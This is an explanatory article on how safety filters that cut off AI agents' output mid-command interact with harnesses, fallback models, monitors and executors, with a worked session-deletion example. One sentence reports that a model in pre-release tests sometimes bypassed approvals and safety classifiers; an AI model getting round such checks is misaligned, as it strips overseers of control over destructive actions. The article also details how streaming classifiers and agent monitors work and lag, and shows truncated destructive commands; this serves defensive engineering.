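# What happens when safety filters cut off an AI agent's actions mid-command

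## How does an agent's command reach the world, and where can a filter cut it?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by issuing commands, reading their results and issuing more. The model produces only text, and other programs act on that text by running the query, editing the file or sending the email. AI companies also run safety filters, which are classifiers or rules, separate from the model, that can block or stop its output when it looks dangerous. In a chat, the reader loses the end of an answer, but with an agent, the filter may cut off the second half of an instruction to a database, or the last two steps of a task that has already switched something off.

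### The path of one command

Take an invented case, the session clean-up. A company sells software to other businesses and keeps their data in one shared database, where each customer, or tenant, has a number. Every time somebody signs in, the database gains a row in a table named `sessions`, and the rows pile up after the sessions expire. Customer 42 wants its expired ones gone. An agent gets the task, which has four steps:

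1. Pause the security job that scans the sessions table, so that it does not mistake the deletion for an attack.
2. Delete customer 42's expired sessions.
3. Resume the security job.
4. Email the customer that the work is complete.

The second step is a query in SQL, the standard language for databases:

`DELETE FROM sessions WHERE expired = true AND tenant_id = 42`

Everything after WHERE narrows the deletion. A row goes only if its session has expired and it belongs to customer 42.

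The language model generates the query one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The model wraps the query in a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, usually in the data format JSON. Here the function might be `run_sql`, with the query as its only argument. The model takes the function's name from a list of available tools that the developer sends with each request. Each entry in the list has a name, a description and a schema for the tool's arguments.

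The harness, the software around the model, receives the tokens, often as a stream while the model is still writing, and assembles them into the finished call. It then sends the query to the executor, the program that carries out the command, here the database. The database deletes the rows and returns a count. The harness passes the count back to the model with the call's identifier, and the model writes its next call. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, a documentation page for developers who build on the company's Claude models, has short sample code for this loop. The code sends the conversation to the model, runs any tools the response calls for, adds the results to the conversation, and repeats until a response calls for no tool.

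In real harnesses, one response can hold several tool calls, and some tools, such as web search, run on Anthropic's servers instead of the developer's. But nothing outside the conversation changes until an executor acts. Such a change, like a deleted row or a sent email, is called a side effect. A filter that watches the model's text acts before the side effects that text would cause, so it can stop the next command from reaching the database but can't recall one already sent.

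### Three places where a stop can fall

A filter can stop a model partway through writing a command, so that the harness receives only a fragment, such as `DELETE FROM sessions WHERE exp`. This is called a cut-off command. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a classifier can stop a response before any output or mid-stream, after part of the output has been sent, and developers should treat partial output as incomplete and discard it. This is good advice, but developers may not follow it. What happens to the fragment depends on how the harness handles it and whether the executor can interpret it.

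A harder case arises when the model puts the pause and the deletion into one response and the filter cuts it off while it is writing the deletion. The harness then has one complete call and one incomplete one. If it runs each call as soon as its text is complete, it has already paused the security job.

A check can also stop a finished command before it reaches the database. The check might be a classifier that reads the complete call or a person who has to approve it. This is the mildest place to stop, because the query has not run and nobody has to guess the rest of an incomplete command. However, in the tests behind Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, a model announcement from September 2026, the model could still sometimes bypass approvals and the classifiers of its automatic mode.

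A filter can also stop the agent between two commands of a task. Suppose the agent has paused the security job, and the harness sends the confirmation back to the model. That message is a new request, and a filter can block it before the model writes any tokens. No command was cut short, but the security job stays off until someone notices. The system is in a partial state, with some of the intended changes made and others missing. A stop after the third step would be nearly harmless, since the customer would only miss an email. The harm depends on what the agent had already done, and a filter that checks only the current text may have no information about that.

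In a simple loop, the model writes nothing while it waits for the executor to return a result, so an output filter has nothing to cut. A database crash halfway through a deletion is a different fault with its own remedies.

Four terms from database and software engineering describe how much damage an interruption can do:

- The deletion is *atomic* if the database removes either all of customer 42's expired sessions or none of them, even when a fault interrupts the work.
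- A command is *idempotent* if running it twice has the same effect as running it once, which holds for the deletion (as long as no further sessions expire in between) and fails for the email.
- A *rollback* restores the state that held before a change, so that the deleted rows are back in the table.
- *Compensation* is a new action that offsets one nobody can roll back, such as a second email to correct a first that went out too early.

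A database can make the single query atomic. Nothing in the path from model to executor makes the four steps atomic as a group.

### Filters, refusals, length limits and lost connections

An agent's output can end early for several reasons, and only some of them leave broken text.

The model itself may decline. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes training, which teaches the model to turn down dangerous requests, from classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor the interaction and block the response. A model that declines normally writes an ordinary reply and finishes it. It may well abandon the clean-up after the first step, but it can mention that the security job is still off, or turn it back on before stopping. When a filter cuts the response, the model has no chance to do either. Confusingly, Anthropic's programming interface labels the classifier's stop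 a "refusal", the word most people would use for the model's own decision.

A length limit is closer to a filter in its effects. Developers set a maximum number of tokens for each response, and generation stops when the count reaches it, even in the middle of a tool call. The remedy in Anthropic's documentation for an incomplete tool call is to send the request again with a higher limit. Long agent sessions can also fill the context window, the most text a model can handle at once, which cuts off the response too.

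Apart from the label giving the reason for the stop, `DELETE FROM sessions WHERE exp` is the same string whether a filter or a token limit cut it off, and a parser or database that receives it will treat it the same way. Evidence about how software has handled commands cut off by length limits therefore applies directly to filter cuts. It is less useful for estimating how often filters cut commands or where the cuts land, because a token limit falls at an arbitrary point while a filter reacts to content. Filter cuts probably cluster around commands such as those that switch off a monitor or delete login records.

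Retrying with a higher token limit lets the model finish a command that ran out of tokens, but after a filter's cut, sending the same request to the same model will most likely trigger the same filter. Anthropic designed its service around that expectation. Once a fallback model has taken over a conversation, later requests that allow a fallback go straight to that model for about an hour, which avoids paying for an attempt that Anthropic says "would predictably be declined again". A harness that responds to every truncation by raising the token limit and retrying will therefore fix cuts caused by the token limit but usually not those caused by a filter.

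A lost connection can also break a command at any point, but the cause is unrelated to the content, so an identical request may succeed a minute later. Anthropic treats such failures differently from filter stops. It returns rate-limit, overload and server errors to the developer unchanged, and only a classifier's decision triggers the switch to a fallback model. Connections can also fail between the harness and the database. In that case the command was complete and may already have run, and only the reply is missing.

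### Why filters cut legitimate work

Safety filters fire on ordinary work as well as attacks, so they can leave legitimate commands half-finished, which is harder to tolerate than a half-finished attack. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside its scope, and a false negative as a classifier missing content inside it. Reducing one type of error tends to increase the other. To miss fewer attacks, Anthropic openly sets its classifiers to fire on some requests it knows are probably benign. This "safety margin" leaves less room for disguised attacks because a request must look clearly safe to get through. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, the company made the margin much larger than at any earlier launch.

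The session clean-up could plausibly fall in that band, because an intruder covering their tracks might also switch off a monitor and then delete login records, using much the same commands.

Anthropic warns in its documentation that benign cybersecurity work, beneficial life-science work and benign machine-learning work can trigger the filters. One classifier looks for attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, and a field named "reasoning" in a tool's input is a common trigger. A developer who adds such a field so that the agent records why it ran each query could therefore cause the filter to stop the agent.

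Anthropic's billing rules are some evidence of which filters misfire most. When a classifier blocks a request before any output, the company charges for it only in categories where it measures few false positives. As of September 2026, those were biology, the development of competing AI models, and the extraction of reasoning. The list did not include cybersecurity, the category whose filter an agent with access to servers and databases is most likely to trigger.

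Besides false positives, Anthropic's filters also cut off some legitimate work by design. The biology filter blocks professional virology and toxicology, and with Fable 5.1 the cybersecurity filter still redirected penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its own systems.

When Anthropic made Fable 5 generally available on June 9, 2026, it said the model's safeguards triggered, on average, in less than 5% of sessions. For a company that runs a thousand agent sessions a day, 5% would mean fifty with at least one trigger. The share of sessions with a broken command can't be higher than the share with a trigger, and is probably much lower, because the figure includes requests that a classifier blocked before the model had written anything. The figure is also an average over all users, so an agent that administers servers all day could trigger the safeguards far more often.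 After a trigger, another Claude model takes over automatically in most of Anthropic's own applications. Developers who use the programming interface must set up this fallback themselves, as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains, and without it the agent stops.

The rate has both risen and fallen since June. Three weeks after the launch, Anthropic added a classifier to counter a newly reported way around the safeguards, and acknowledged that it would flag more benign requests during routine coding and debugging. In August, a retrained biology classifier cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. In September, with Fable 5.1, Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its coding agent, to expect around 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session than under the previous safeguards on Fable 5. By then the interventions had become a major criticism among developers,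 according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic still described Fable 5.1's safeguards as more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5, a less restricted model.

These figures don't update the 5%. The August figure counts biology fallbacks, the September figure counts cybersecurity interventions in a single product, and neither comes with a baseline. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). According to its product page, many cybersecurity and biology queries still go to less capable models, but the page gives no trigger rate.

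Benchmarks show how filters treat work that isn't an attack. Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert academic knowledge, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from June 2026. But exam questions are not agent tasks, and these involve more biology and chemistry than most people's work does. Two tests closer to the session clean-up are OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, and AutomationBench, which tests business workflows. The safeguards intervened on some tasks in both. Anthropic reports that no other model took over those tasks, so Fable 5 scored zero on them in both tests, and Fable 5.1 scored zero on them in OSWorld.

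## What does the receiving program see when a filter cuts the output?

*From Judgment to Interference* (2025) explains that when a filter waits for the end of a response, the service must either send the text unchecked, so the user receives any harmful part before the filter catches it, or hold the text back and make everyone wait longer. Streaming classifiers avoid this by judging the response while the model is still writing it. But they have to judge incomplete text, and they often decide a little late, after the service has already sent some of it.

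### Judging half a text

A streaming classifier runs alongside the model. *FreoStream* (2026) gives a standard definition, in which the classifier takes the user's request, the tokens so far and the newest token at each step, and returns a judgement (safe or unsafe) and an action (continue or block). The response ends at the first unsafe judgement. Usually the classifier computes a score, and the operator chooses the threshold at which the response stops.

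Classifiers trained only on complete responses are bad at catching unsafe responses while they are still streaming. In *Run One, Get Two*, Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026) trained one version of their classifier with a single label at the end of each response, and it caught 19.9% of unsafe responses during streaming. A version trained with labels at 128 additional points inside each response caught 83.5%. The two versions did about equally well on complete responses.

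Checking every token also slows generation. In the same tests, a separate guard model as large as the model it monitored increased the time per token by 84 to 89%. A probe, which reads the generating model's internal activations, added less than 2% but missed more.

Developers save computation in ways that can delay a classifier's decision. The classifier in *PGuard* (2026) can score only some of the tokens and pass suspicious text to a slower model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar cascade that Anthropic tested, in which a classifier that needs little computation screened every exchange and sent about 10% of the traffic to one that needs more. The company's classifiers of this type first process the prompt alone, then evaluate the response in batches of tokens as the model produces them. For the version that used probes, the researchers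 also averaged scores over several neighbouring tokens in training, so that one odd token would not cause a whole response to be flagged.

Some delay would remain even with unlimited computing power, because harmful and harmless texts often begin the same way. The clean-up, for example, would begin like an intruder's deletion of login records. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) tries to avoid this delay with a classifier that estimates how harmful the likely continuations are. On streamed output, the classifier's F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, was 81.9 out of 100, compared with 80.4 for Qwen3Guard-Stream, an open guard model from Alibaba. Forecasting can stop a bad command earlier, but it also means acting on text that contains nothing harmful yet.

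### How early, and how often wrong

Zibakhsh and colleagues fed 813 unsafe responses to three classifiers, one token at a time. They set each classifier's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of a set of safe responses. Qwen3Guard-Stream caught 84.7% of the unsafe responses, the researchers' own classifier 83.6%, and a probe that takes little compute 71.8%. The median delay between the start of the unsafe passage and the flag was five tokens for the researchers' classifier and seven for the other two. With a limit of 1%, the three caught between 48.5% and 61.0% of the unsafe responses, and the median delay rose to between 8 and 17 tokens.

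A seven-token delay hardly matters in an essay, but the deletion query in the session clean-up is only about thirteen tokens long. If the content that triggers the filter starts at `DELETE` and the filter reacts seven tokens later, the cut falls inside the WHERE clause, which limits what gets deleted. With a 17-token delay, the query is already complete. These results are extrapolated from a test that used ordinary responses and a very small generating model, so the delay may be different for commands.

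*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) filters in a coarser unit, the sentence. It holds tokens in a buffer until a sentence ends, and shows the sentence to the user only after a classifier has passed it. It caught 90.5% of unsafe responses within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones. A short SQL query usually has no full stop, so a filter of this type would probably judge the query as a whole, which would be an advantage for commands.

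A false-alarm rate of 7.41% would make an agent nearly unusable. If an agent writes twenty harmless responses during a task, and each has an independent 7.41% chance of triggering the filter, the chance of at least one false stop is 1 − (1 − 0.0741)²⁰, or about 79%. The false-alarm rate should be lower in real work, because many of the safe responses in these benchmarks answer provocative questions.

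Production systems also flag traffic at far lower rates. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flagged 0.05% of Anthropic's production traffic, against 0.38% for an earlier generation. Even at 0.05% per exchange, the chance of at least one flag in two hundred exchanges is roughly 10%, if flags are independent. That system covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so its flag rate is weak evidence about cybersecurity filters.

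Some false alarms come so early that they can hardly depend on the response. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) tested a guard model on 332 matched pairs. Each pair had two responses to the same prompt, one that turned harmful partway through and one that never did. Before corrective training, the guard flagged both responses in 45.8% of pairs and neither in 40.4%, and got only 13.9% right. In an intermediate version, 37.4% of the false alarms on standard benchmarks came within the first three tokens of the response, which suggests that the guard was reacting to the prompt. These early false alarms are less disruptive to an agent than later ones, since a stop at the third token will usually come before the model has begun a tool call.

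### Anthropic's stream, event by event

A streamed response from a Claude model reaches the harness as a series of events. When the classifier cuts a response that holds the whole pause and half the deletion, and there is no fallback model, the harness receives roughly this:

1. A `message_start` event opens the response. The stop signal, a field named `stop_reason`, is still empty.
2. A `content_block_start` event opens the first tool call, which pauses the security job. Further events deliver its arguments piece by piece, and `content_block_stop` closes it.
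3. The second tool call opens, and pieces of the deletion query arrive.
4. The classifier fires, and no more of the query comes.
5. A `message_delta` event arrives with the stop signal `refusal`. Next to it, a field named `stop_details` gives the policy category, for example `cyber`.

According to Anthropic, the stop signal comes only in `message_delta`. From the end of step 2 until step 5, the harness therefore has a complete, valid call to pause the security job and no sign that the response will end in a refusal. If it waits for the stop signal, it can discard both calls, but if it runs each call as soon as the block closes, it may well have paused the job before the signal arrives. This is an inference from the order of the events, and the outcome depends on how long the model spends on the second call.

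Web services report the outcome of a request with a status code, where 200 means success and codes from 400 upwards mean an error. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that when a classifier stops the output, the receiving program gets a successful response with the stop signal `refusal`, whereas a request that fails the service's input checks produces a 400 error.

Monitoring that counts errors will therefore never show a classifier's stop, and Anthropic advises developers to log refusals as a separate signal. In batch jobs, the result of a refused request has the type `succeeded`. The content doesn't reliably reveal a refusal either. In Anthropic's sample of a mid-stream refusal, the content is a normal text block containing "Hello..", and only the stop signal and its details show that something is missing. Software should check the stop signal rather than the refusal category,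 which can be empty.

Anthropic tells developers to discard partial output and reset the conversation before continuing. Discarding the output is easy if the harness hasn't run any of it. Resetting the conversation can remove part of the agent's record of its own work.

### What the fallback model gets to know

Developers can ask Anthropic's service to pass a refused request to a fallback model within the same call. If the classifier stopped the first model before it produced any output, the response names the fallback model and begins with a block of type `fallback`, which marks the change.

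When a filter stops the output mid-stream, the service closes the open block, inserts the `fallback` block and lets the second model continue on the same stream. The half-written deletion therefore gets a closing event too, and a harness that treats every closing event as proof of a complete call would mistake the fragment for a finished command. The final stop signal applies to the second model's output, so it may be an ordinary `end_turn` or `tool_use`. Software that checks only for `refusal` would miss the interruption, so it has to check for the `fallback` block as well. Both consequences are inferences from the documented format.

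The second model receives only the text blocks from the partial output, not the tool calls. If the harness has already paused the security job, the second model may receive a sentence such as "I'll pause the security job first", but not the call or its result. It could then pause the job a second time, or delete the sessions and leave the job paused. This affects only calls in the interrupted response. Earlier calls and their results are in the conversation that the developer sent, so the second model can read them.

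Anthropic's rules for the next request have the same gap. The developer keeps the text, the `fallback` block in its exact position, and everything after the last `fallback` block, but drops the first model's reasoning and its calls to tools that the harness runs. Calls to tools that run on Anthropic's own servers, such as web search, are kept only if their results are present. These rules make sense if the harness has run nothing from the interrupted response. But if it has already run the pause call, following the rules deletes the conversation's only record of that call.

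Without streaming, the harness never receives the fragment, and the fallback model answers without it. The usage record still includes the first attempt, and the developer still pays for its output. For an agent that changes databases, this mode removes the risk of acting early on an interrupted response, but the wait is longer.

Anthropic's development kit can also handle the retry on the developer's side. It sends the original request to the second model and joins the new events onto the open stream, so the stream may contain two calls to pause the job, one from each model. The fallback setting doesn't carry over to model calls that a tool makes, so a subagent can end in a plain refusal even when its parent agent has a fallback.

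Developers who write their own retry normally have to pay again to store the conversation in the new model's cache when they switch models. Anthropic offsets this cost with a fallback credit, a one-time code that comes with the refusal. AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)*, which covers Claude Fable 5 on Amazon's Bedrock platform, allows two forms of retry. The developer can repeat the refused request exactly, or add one message with the partial output so that the fallback model continues where the first one stopped. The second option seems to contradict the advice to discard partial output.

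The two rules are compatible if "discard" means that nobody should run the fragment or present it as an answer, but another model may still use it as context. Reusing the fragment this way saves some rewriting if it is part of an essay. For a half-written command, the exact repeat looks safer. Anthropic's own server-side fallback is consistent with this, since it passes on no tool calls.

### Signals from other providers

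OpenAI marks the end of a command more explicitly. Its Responses interface sends the harness a separate event when the arguments of a tool call are final, according to OpenAI's *Streaming events*. The whole response then ends with a `response.completed`, `response.incomplete` or `response.failed` event. A harness that runs the call before that last event arrives still has the same problem as with Anthropic.

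An incomplete response also includes a reason. OpenAI's *Get a model response* lists the token limit, the content filter and a few others, including `steered`, which means the developer sent a new instruction while the model was writing. OpenAI specifies that a steered response stops at "a safe output boundary", but doesn't say the same of a response stopped by the content filter.

Other OpenAI safeguards produce errors, with codes such as `bio_policy` for biology and `misalignment_policy_violation` for an agent that may have misread its instructions. The safeguards described in OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* can temporarily limit access to a model while the company reviews suspicious activity. For users who may be violating its policies, OpenAI can also delay the stream while it runs extra checks, and if a check fails, no tokens arrive (OpenAI, *Safety checks*).

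Microsoft adds its own filters to the OpenAI models it sells through its Azure cloud. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, Azure returns a 400 error when a filter blocks the prompt, and a successful response with the stop signal `content_filter` when a filter blocks the output. If the filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, and the only sign is an error message in the filter results. A normal stop signal from Azure therefore doesn't prove that a filter checked the command.

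The table compares the signals. It gives the signal names in use in 2025 for Google's Gemini, GLM (from the Chinese company Zhipu), DeepSeek and Bedrock's own filters (Guardrails).

| Service | Signal | Partial output | Response or error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | `stop_reason: "refusal"` | Yes, after a stop in mid-stream | Response (200) |
| OpenAI, content filter | `incomplete_details.reason: "content_filter"` | Possible; items can have the status `incomplete` | Response marked incomplete |
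| OpenAI, policy block | Error code, such as `bio_policy` | None if the block comes before streaming | Error |
| Azure OpenAI, prompt | Error code `content_filter` | No | Error (400) |
| Azure OpenAI, output | `finish_reason: "content_filter"` | Yes in a stream; otherwise rarely | Response (200) |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | `stopReason: "guardrail_intervened"` | In a stream, whatever has already gone out | Response |
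| Gemini | `finishReason: "SAFETY"` | In a stream, whatever has already gone out | Response |
| GLM | `finish_reason: "sensitive"` | In a stream, whatever has already gone out | Response |
| DeepSeek | `finish_reason: "content_filter"` | In a stream, whatever has already gone out | Response |

Most of these services report a filter's stop in a normal response, so the harness has to check a field to detect it. The field and its value differ between services. A harness written for `content_filter` will not recognise `sensitive` or `refusal` unless its developer has added them, so the safest default is to run nothing when the stop signal is unfamiliar.

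### Verdicts that arrive after the action

Some services let developers run the safety check while the output is streaming, so the text is sent immediately and the result of the check arrives later. This makes a chat feel faster, but an agent may have finished the action by the time the result arrives.

By default, Azure buffers the output, checks it and releases it in chunks. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes the alternative, the Asynchronous Filter, which sends every token immediately and guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. The deletion query is 60 characters long, and all four commands of the session clean-up could fit within those 1,000 characters.

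In this mode, a harness that runs its commands when it receives the `stop` signal can act before the last filter results arrive. In Microsoft's sample of a harmless response, a message with filter results comes after the chunk containing `stop`. The harness would have to wait for the stream to close to have all the results. Microsoft recommends that when a late signal arrives, applications redact text they have already displayed, but redaction can't restore rows that a command has already deleted.

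Amazon Bedrock offers the same choice. In the default synchronous mode, Guardrails scans each chunk before sending it, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. In asynchronous mode, the chunks go out immediately, and Guardrails blocks later ones once it finds a problem. AWS gives no limit for the delay before blocking starts. AWS's *GuardrailStreamConfiguration* (2026) lists the same setting for ConverseStream, Bedrock's streaming interface for conversations.

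Agents that developers build themselves can also act before a check finishes. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a software library for building agents, checks on the user's input ran in parallel with the agent by default as of late 2025. If a check failed, the library stopped the agent, which could already have run tools. A blocking mode made the agent wait for the check. According to OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, the company's separate Guardrails library completes all checks by default before it shows any output. If the developer turns on streaming, the output goes to the user as soon as the input checks have passed.

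OpenAI also runs a monitor for agents, which looks for signs that an agent has misread its instructions when it accesses or transfers sensitive data or makes destructive changes. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* says the system reviews the model's reasoning and actions asynchronously and can stop a conversation, but can miss problems and flag legitimate work. OpenAI recommends human approval for consequential actions as well.

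In the Responses interface, the monitor can block further execution only if the request uses persisted reasoning, a WebSocket connection or OpenAI's method for compacting long conversations. Otherwise, OpenAI can alert the developer but doesn't automatically stop the conversation. The older Chat Completions interface doesn't have this monitoring.

The receiving program gets a 403 error if the filter blocks the response before streaming begins. If the block comes later, the error arrives after some of the output, and the developer should then stop sending the agent's actions to the executor and not retry automatically. Each OpenAI safety alert has a field named `request_paused`, which shows whether the system registered the block, but OpenAI's *Retrieve a safety alert* states that this field does not confirm that the response stopped running.

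In the session clean-up, the monitor might classify the deletion as potentially unintended destructive activity after the rows are gone and while the security job is still off. If the monitor then ends the conversation, the agent can't turn the job back on there, because the conversation cannot resume. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution* recommends reviewing the work the agent has already done, so a person would have to notice that the job is off.

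## When does a cut-off command still run?

If a harness ignores the stop signal or never receives one, the only remaining protection is the executor's syntax check. The executor runs the fragment if it happens to be a valid command, and otherwise returns an error and changes nothing.

### The condition

Let L be the set of strings that an executor accepts as complete commands, w the full command the model was writing, and u the part that reached the executor. A cut removes only the end of w, so u is a proper prefix of w, meaning that w is u followed by at least one more character.

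If the cut-off command is not valid, the executor rejects it and the cut is harmless. If it is valid but does something different from the full command, the cut is dangerous. Occasionally the cut removes only a final semicolon or a trailing comment, so the command has the same effect as the full one and the cut is harmless.

A cut-off command can disrupt an agent's work even when no wrong command runs. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026), which tested agents that build financial models, describes a shell call that hit a 16,384-token output limit in the middle of its argument. The tool received an empty command and returned only an empty-command error, so the model resent the same oversized call for about 16 turns, until the service rejected the whole conversation. The researchers then changed the error message to explain that the output limit had cut off the command.

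A format is prefix-free if no valid string is the beginning of a longer valid string. Every cut is then detectable, because cutting a valid string short always leaves an invalid one. For example, no subscriber's telephone number is the beginning of another's, so the exchange can connect a call at the last digit.

A JSON object, the usual wrapper for a tool call's arguments, is also prefix-free, and counting brackets is enough to prove it. Read the object from the left with a counter that goes up by one at every `{` or `[` and down by one at every `}` or `]`, skipping any brackets inside quoted strings. The first character raises the counter to one, and it returns to zero only at the final `}`. Every proper prefix therefore leaves at least one bracket open and can't be a complete object. (Spaces after the final brace are an exception, but losing them changes nothing.)

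A parser can't tell from a bare number alone whether it was cut off. `4`, `42` and `420` are all valid JSON, so a parser that receives `4` doesn't know whether more digits were coming. Williams (2015), in *JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Text Sequences*, an internet standard for sending many JSON values in a row, explains that objects, arrays and strings mark their own end, while numbers and the words `true`, `false` and `null` do not. The standard therefore requires a line feed after each value as a "canary". A parser that finds `123` with no whitespace after it must drop the value, since the sender may have been sending `1234`.

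A series of messages may not be prefix-free even if each message is. Williams's format has no marker for the end of a sequence, so a receiver can't detect whether the last few values are missing. A response with two tool calls has the same weakness. If the filter stops the model after the call that pauses the session clean-up but before the call that deletes it, the harness receives one complete and valid call. Only the stop signal or an unclosed outer array would indicate that a second call was coming.

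### The Vercel change

Five connectors in the AI SDK, Vercel's software library for connecting applications to many providers' models, treated a streamed tool call as finished as soon as the text so far parsed as valid JSON. The connectors were for OpenAI, OpenAI-compatible services, Groq, DeepSeek and Alibaba. In March 2026, Vercel developer gr2m described this as a vulnerability in *fix(security): prevent streaming tool calls from finalizing on parsable partial JSON* (2026). gr2m argued that a model writing `{"query": "test", "limit": 10}` might produce `{"query": "test"}` on the way, and the SDK would then run the query without the limit. A reviewer replied that "this argument is not correct".

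The reviewer was right about well-formed JSON. After `"test"`, the longer object continues with a comma and the shorter one with a closing brace, so the model never generates the shorter object while writing the longer one. To reproduce the fault, the regression test that came with the change had to use `{"query": "test"}, "limit": 10}`, which has a stray brace in the middle and isn't valid JSON.

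The project merged the change on the day gr2m proposed it, and the SDK now completes these calls only after the stream has ended. The change is sound, though the example is a poor argument for it. Models sometimes write malformed JSON, and if one wrote the string from the test, the old code would run a query with no limit. The new code waits for the whole string, which a strict parser rejects. Waiting also lets the harness read the stop signal before it runs anything. The old shortcut also depended on how strict the parser was, because a parser that repairs its input would have treated almost any fragment as finished.

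But a stream also ends when a filter cuts it off, so the end of the stream doesn't prove that the model finished. After a cut, the SDK is left with half an argument that the JSON parser has to reject. In describing the change, gr2m wrote that tool calls "always receive complete arguments", which is too strong for this case.

### The session query, cut in four places

SQL gives much less protection than JSON. In PostgreSQL, an open-source database, a command ends at a semicolon or at the end of the input, according to the manual's *SQL Syntax* chapter. The deletion from the session clean-up, `DELETE FROM sessions WHERE expired = true AND tenant_id = 42`, can therefore be cut off in several places and still be a valid command.

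The table gives the outcome for four cuts. With a strict or repairing parser, the query is inside a JSON string, as in an ordinary tool call. A repairing parser adds missing quotes and brackets to make broken JSON valid. In the last column, the harness sends the raw text straight to the database.

| Cut after | Strict JSON parser | Repairing parser | Straight to the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sessions` | Rejects the call | Deletes every session of every customer | Deletes every session of every customer |
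| `WHERE` | Rejects the call | Syntax error from the database | Syntax error from the database |
| `expired = true` | Rejects the call | Deletes every customer's expired sessions | Deletes every customer's expired sessions |
| `tenant_id = 4` | Rejects the call | Deletes customer 4's expired sessions | Deletes customer 4's expired sessions |

The last two columns are identical because, once a parser has closed the string, the database receives the same text it would without the JSON.

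Other cuts are more dangerous. The 60-character query has 59 shorter beginnings. PostgreSQL would accept eleven of them (assuming that no other table or column has a name that matches a fragment), and none of the eleven does what the full query would do. Six empty the table, including `DELETE FROM sessions WHER`, because PostgreSQL lets a query give a table a temporary name by adding a word after it, and reads `WHER` as such a name. Four delete every customer's expired sessions, since `WHERE expired` means the same as `WHERE expired = true`. The remaining one deletes sessions belonging to customer 4.

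Models write in tokens, so a cut inside the word `WHERE` is unlikely, and a cut between the 4 and the 2 is possible only if the model writes numbers digit by digit. Cuts between words are realistic. Zibakhsh and colleagues measured median delays of five and seven tokens. If each word or sign is one token, the harness would receive `DELETE FROM sessions WHERE expired` after five tokens, or the fragment ending in `true` after seven. Both of these run, though the cuts would fall elsewhere in another query.

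Wrapping a command in a strict format keeps it from running if it is cut off. SQL has no required closing mark, so a cut-off query may still be valid, but the JSON around it needs a closing quote and brace. A strict parser that finds them missing never passes the query on. This requires no extra work, since tool calls are in JSON anyway.

A cut-off SQL command that still runs usually affects more rows than the full command would have, because SQL puts the restrictions last. Each condition joined with AND excludes rows from a deletion, so cutting conditions off the end puts rows back in. (Conditions joined with OR add rows, so cutting those makes a deletion narrower.) Many administrative commands also put restrictions last. For example, `kubectl delete pods --all --namespace=staging` removes the running programs in a company's test environment. If the text stops after `--all`, the command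 removes those in the current default environment, which might be the one that serves customers.

If a safety filter cuts off the deletion command and the fragment still runs, the filter will have made a command meant to remove one customer's expired sessions remove everybody's.

### What a repairing parser takes away

Jiang, in *Why your LLM tool calls silently break*, presents a repair program named Suture, which sits between the model provider and the harness. When a stream ends early, Suture adds the characters needed to close the JSON, so `{"city":"Par` becomes `{"city":"Par"}`. Jiang tests that the repaired output parses for any prefix of any valid JSON value. JSON objects are prefix-free, meaning that a cut-off object normally fails to parse, but Suture makes every cut-off object parse.

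Jiang wants this because retrying means paying for a long response a second time, and the retry may hit the same limit. Discarding the fragment wastes text that may lack only a quote and a brace. For a program that shows a list on a screen, a list that is one item short is often better than an error. Jiang concedes that Suture can't restore data that never arrived, but counts it as an advantage that the receiving program "never knows anything was wrong". For an agent with access to a database, that is the main problem. Suture passes complete events through unchanged, so the stop signal should still reach the harness, but a harness that relied on the parse error to detect a cut no longer gets that error.

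How much protection remains depends on what the parser repairs. *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that Terminus-2, a harness that receives shell keystrokes inside JSON, had a parser that could add missing closing braces but could not repair quotes inside a field. Repairing only braces is much less risky than also repairing quotes, because if the cut falls inside the keystrokes, the string is still open and the parser should still fail. If the cut falls after the closing quote, the keystrokes are complete and only later fields are missing.

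Repair is also safer where a mistake does little harm. The system in *Verifiable LLM-Guided Focal SMT Solving for Quantified Arrays* (2026) asks a model for suggestions to help a logic solver. If the output looks truncated, the system keeps the longest beginning that parses as JSON, then discards any suggestion that fails validation. Losing some suggestions may slow the solver down. *GPTNT* (2026), a benchmark in which models work together to defuse a bomb in a video game, carries out an action if it can recover one from truncated output, and informs the model. Neither approach would work for the session clean-up. `DELETE FROM sessions` is a valid query on an existing table, so it would pass validation, and the model would be informed only after the rows were deleted.

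### Scripts cut during a download

The problem is older than AI agents. Many software projects offer a one-line installation command of the form `curl … | bash`, in which `curl` downloads a script and passes it to Bash, a common Linux shell, as it arrives. Bash reads one line at a time until it has a complete command, as its maintainer explains (Ramey (2018), in *Clarify cases of implicit and explicit line continuation*). It runs that command and then reads on. If the connection breaks partway through, Bash has already run the first part of the script.

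nybble41 (2022) points out in *The malicious "rustdecimal" crate* that the last line to arrive is the most dangerous, because the shell tries to run it even if half of it is missing. *Hold a Healthy Sense of Caution Whenever Running a curl|bash Command* gives a contrived example. A script is meant to run `chmod -R 777 /specific/directory`, which lets every user of the machine read, change and run the files in one directory. If the download stops after the first slash, Bash runs `chmod -R 777 /` instead, which lets every user change every file on the machine.

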